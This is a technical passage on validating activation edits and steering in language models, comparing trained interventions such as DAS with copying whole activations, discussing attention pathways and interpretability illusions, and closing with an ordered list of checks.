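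Qwen2.5-7B was an exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task exceeded it. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because later layers sometimes compensate for restricted neurons, which can distort the measurement.

The low rates are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons outside their natural range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when neurons left that range, but at most 2.6% when they stayed within it. The test also leaves out attention, which passes information between tokens in a language model.

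### Comparing an edit with a whole natural activation

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found that attention accounts for much of the effect of learned edits. They compared DAS with copying the entire activation from another input at the same token and layer. Copying involves no training, so its effect shows how much the network itself transmits through that location. In six unmodified models, DAS changed the output significantly more than copying did at 16,489 of 18,221 locations.

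Copying part of an activation from another input can change the output more than copying all of it. Suppose the two inputs' activations differ by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two coordinates. Copying the whole activation changes the output by 1. Copying only the component along the direction halfway between (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes it by 1.21, because this also changes the second coordinate, which is the same for both inputs.

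Both inputs have the same second coordinate, so if the output depends only on that coordinate, copying both coordinates has no effect. But copying only along the direction halfway between the axes changes the output by 0.5. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this kind of illusion, in which an edit combines a direction that varies but does not affect the output with one that affects the output but does not normally vary. The paper's test removes the part of the edited direction that cannot affect the output. Here that leaves only the second coordinate, and copying it has no effect.

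Tanyel and Ayvaz then repeated the edits with attention fixed at its values from the unedited run. This removed 58% of DAS's total excess effect over whole copying, while whole copying kept 90% of its own effect. Liu and Chen's low rates could therefore leave out unusual pathways that run through attention. But a larger effect does not by itself prove that the edit used such a pathway. At the 4,300 locations where DAS had an effect and whole copying had no significant positive effect, DAS's median effect was only 4% of the effect of replacing the entire input.

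The training objective explains much of the excess. When DAS was trained to make the intended answer as likely as possible, its edits at the last activation before the output had a median effect 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole input, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained it to match the natural effect instead, the median difference was 3%. An edit meant to imitate the network's own behaviour therefore needs to be trained to match a target effect.

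### Why correcting the edited layer is not enough

A generative prior for the edited layer addresses only whether the activation there is plausible. Liu and Chen's edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism often produced activations close to natural ones, so projecting those activations with the prior might change them very little. They did not test a diffusion prior such as the GLP. The GLP's fluency gains do not show that an edit used the right mechanism, because an unusual pathway can also produce fluent text about the right concept.

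Even a natural activation can have an unnatural effect in the wrong context. In Pythia-410m, Tanyel and Ayvaz copied whole activations for the adjective and verb of a film review into a review with the opposite sentiment. At two layers, this moved the output about 20% further than replacing the entire review. Although the copied activations came from a real sentence, none would produce them together with the activations at the other positions.

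It therefore makes sense to check later layers as well, or to penalise unusual activity there when training the edit. Distance in later layers is only a partial check. In Liu and Chen's tests, it was worse at distinguishing edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism than restricting the neurons and measuring the effect on the answer.

### Plausible activations that no prompt produces

Mishra and colleagues reach their result, that steered activations almost surely match no prompt, by an argument about the model's weights. For one steered activation and one candidate prompt, it runs as follows:

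1. Write the squared distance between the two activations as a function g of the model's weights.
2. If the model's internal functions are analytic, meaning that each equals its Taylor series near every point, then g is analytic too.
3. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of weights with probability zero. It is therefore enough to find one setting of the weights for which the two activations differ.

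Prompts are countable, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero. The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), which shows that different prompts almost surely produce different activations, even after a finite amount of training.

The theorem assumes that the starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian. The common GELU activation function is analytic, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not. When the steering vector is the difference between two averages, the proof also assumes that the prompts used to compute the averages vary in length, and that no token position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues consider this true of all practical prompt sets, but many language models use the same start token before every prompt. The proof needs the assumption only to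 find a suitable setting of the weights, so a shared start token probably does not invalidate the result.

The theorem does not cover models that store numbers at low precision, and it does not rule out prompts that produce activations very close to the steered ones. In a test on three small models, Mishra and colleagues compared steered activations with those produced by every token in the vocabulary. None matched, and the closest token was usually the one in the original prompt.

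Exact reachability, meaning that some prompt produces exactly the edited activation, is too strict a standard for an edit. The GLP adds fresh continuous noise, so its corrected activations should almost surely match no prompt, but this does not make them less useful. Exact reachability also does not guarantee plausibility, since a prompt of random characters may produce an activation with very low density.

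### An order of checks

The simplest checks should come first, because a failure there makes the later results hard to interpret:

1. Pass unedited activations through the projector. Any change in the concepts or the output is an error of the correction itself.
2. Apply and correct the edit, then read the concept with a fresh probe. Also read the concepts that should have stayed the same.
3. Compare the corrected activation with held-out natural ones that have the requested concept value. Use the full activation, not a two-dimensional plot, and repeat the comparison in later layers.
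4. Measure the change in the output, and compare it with the effect of copying a whole activation from a real input that has the concept. If the whole copy has no effect, a response to the edit is not evidence that the network normally uses that location.
5. Repeat the edit with later neurons restricted to their natural ranges, and again with attention held at its unedited values. Test several contexts, since some side effects appear only in certain ones.

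The last check matters most to researchers who want to learn how the network works. A birdwatcher who only wants the right species can accept an unusual pathway if corrections reliably improve predictions on new photographs. If the network was trained with interventions, the natural ranges should also include activations from those interventions, because the network learned to respond to them.
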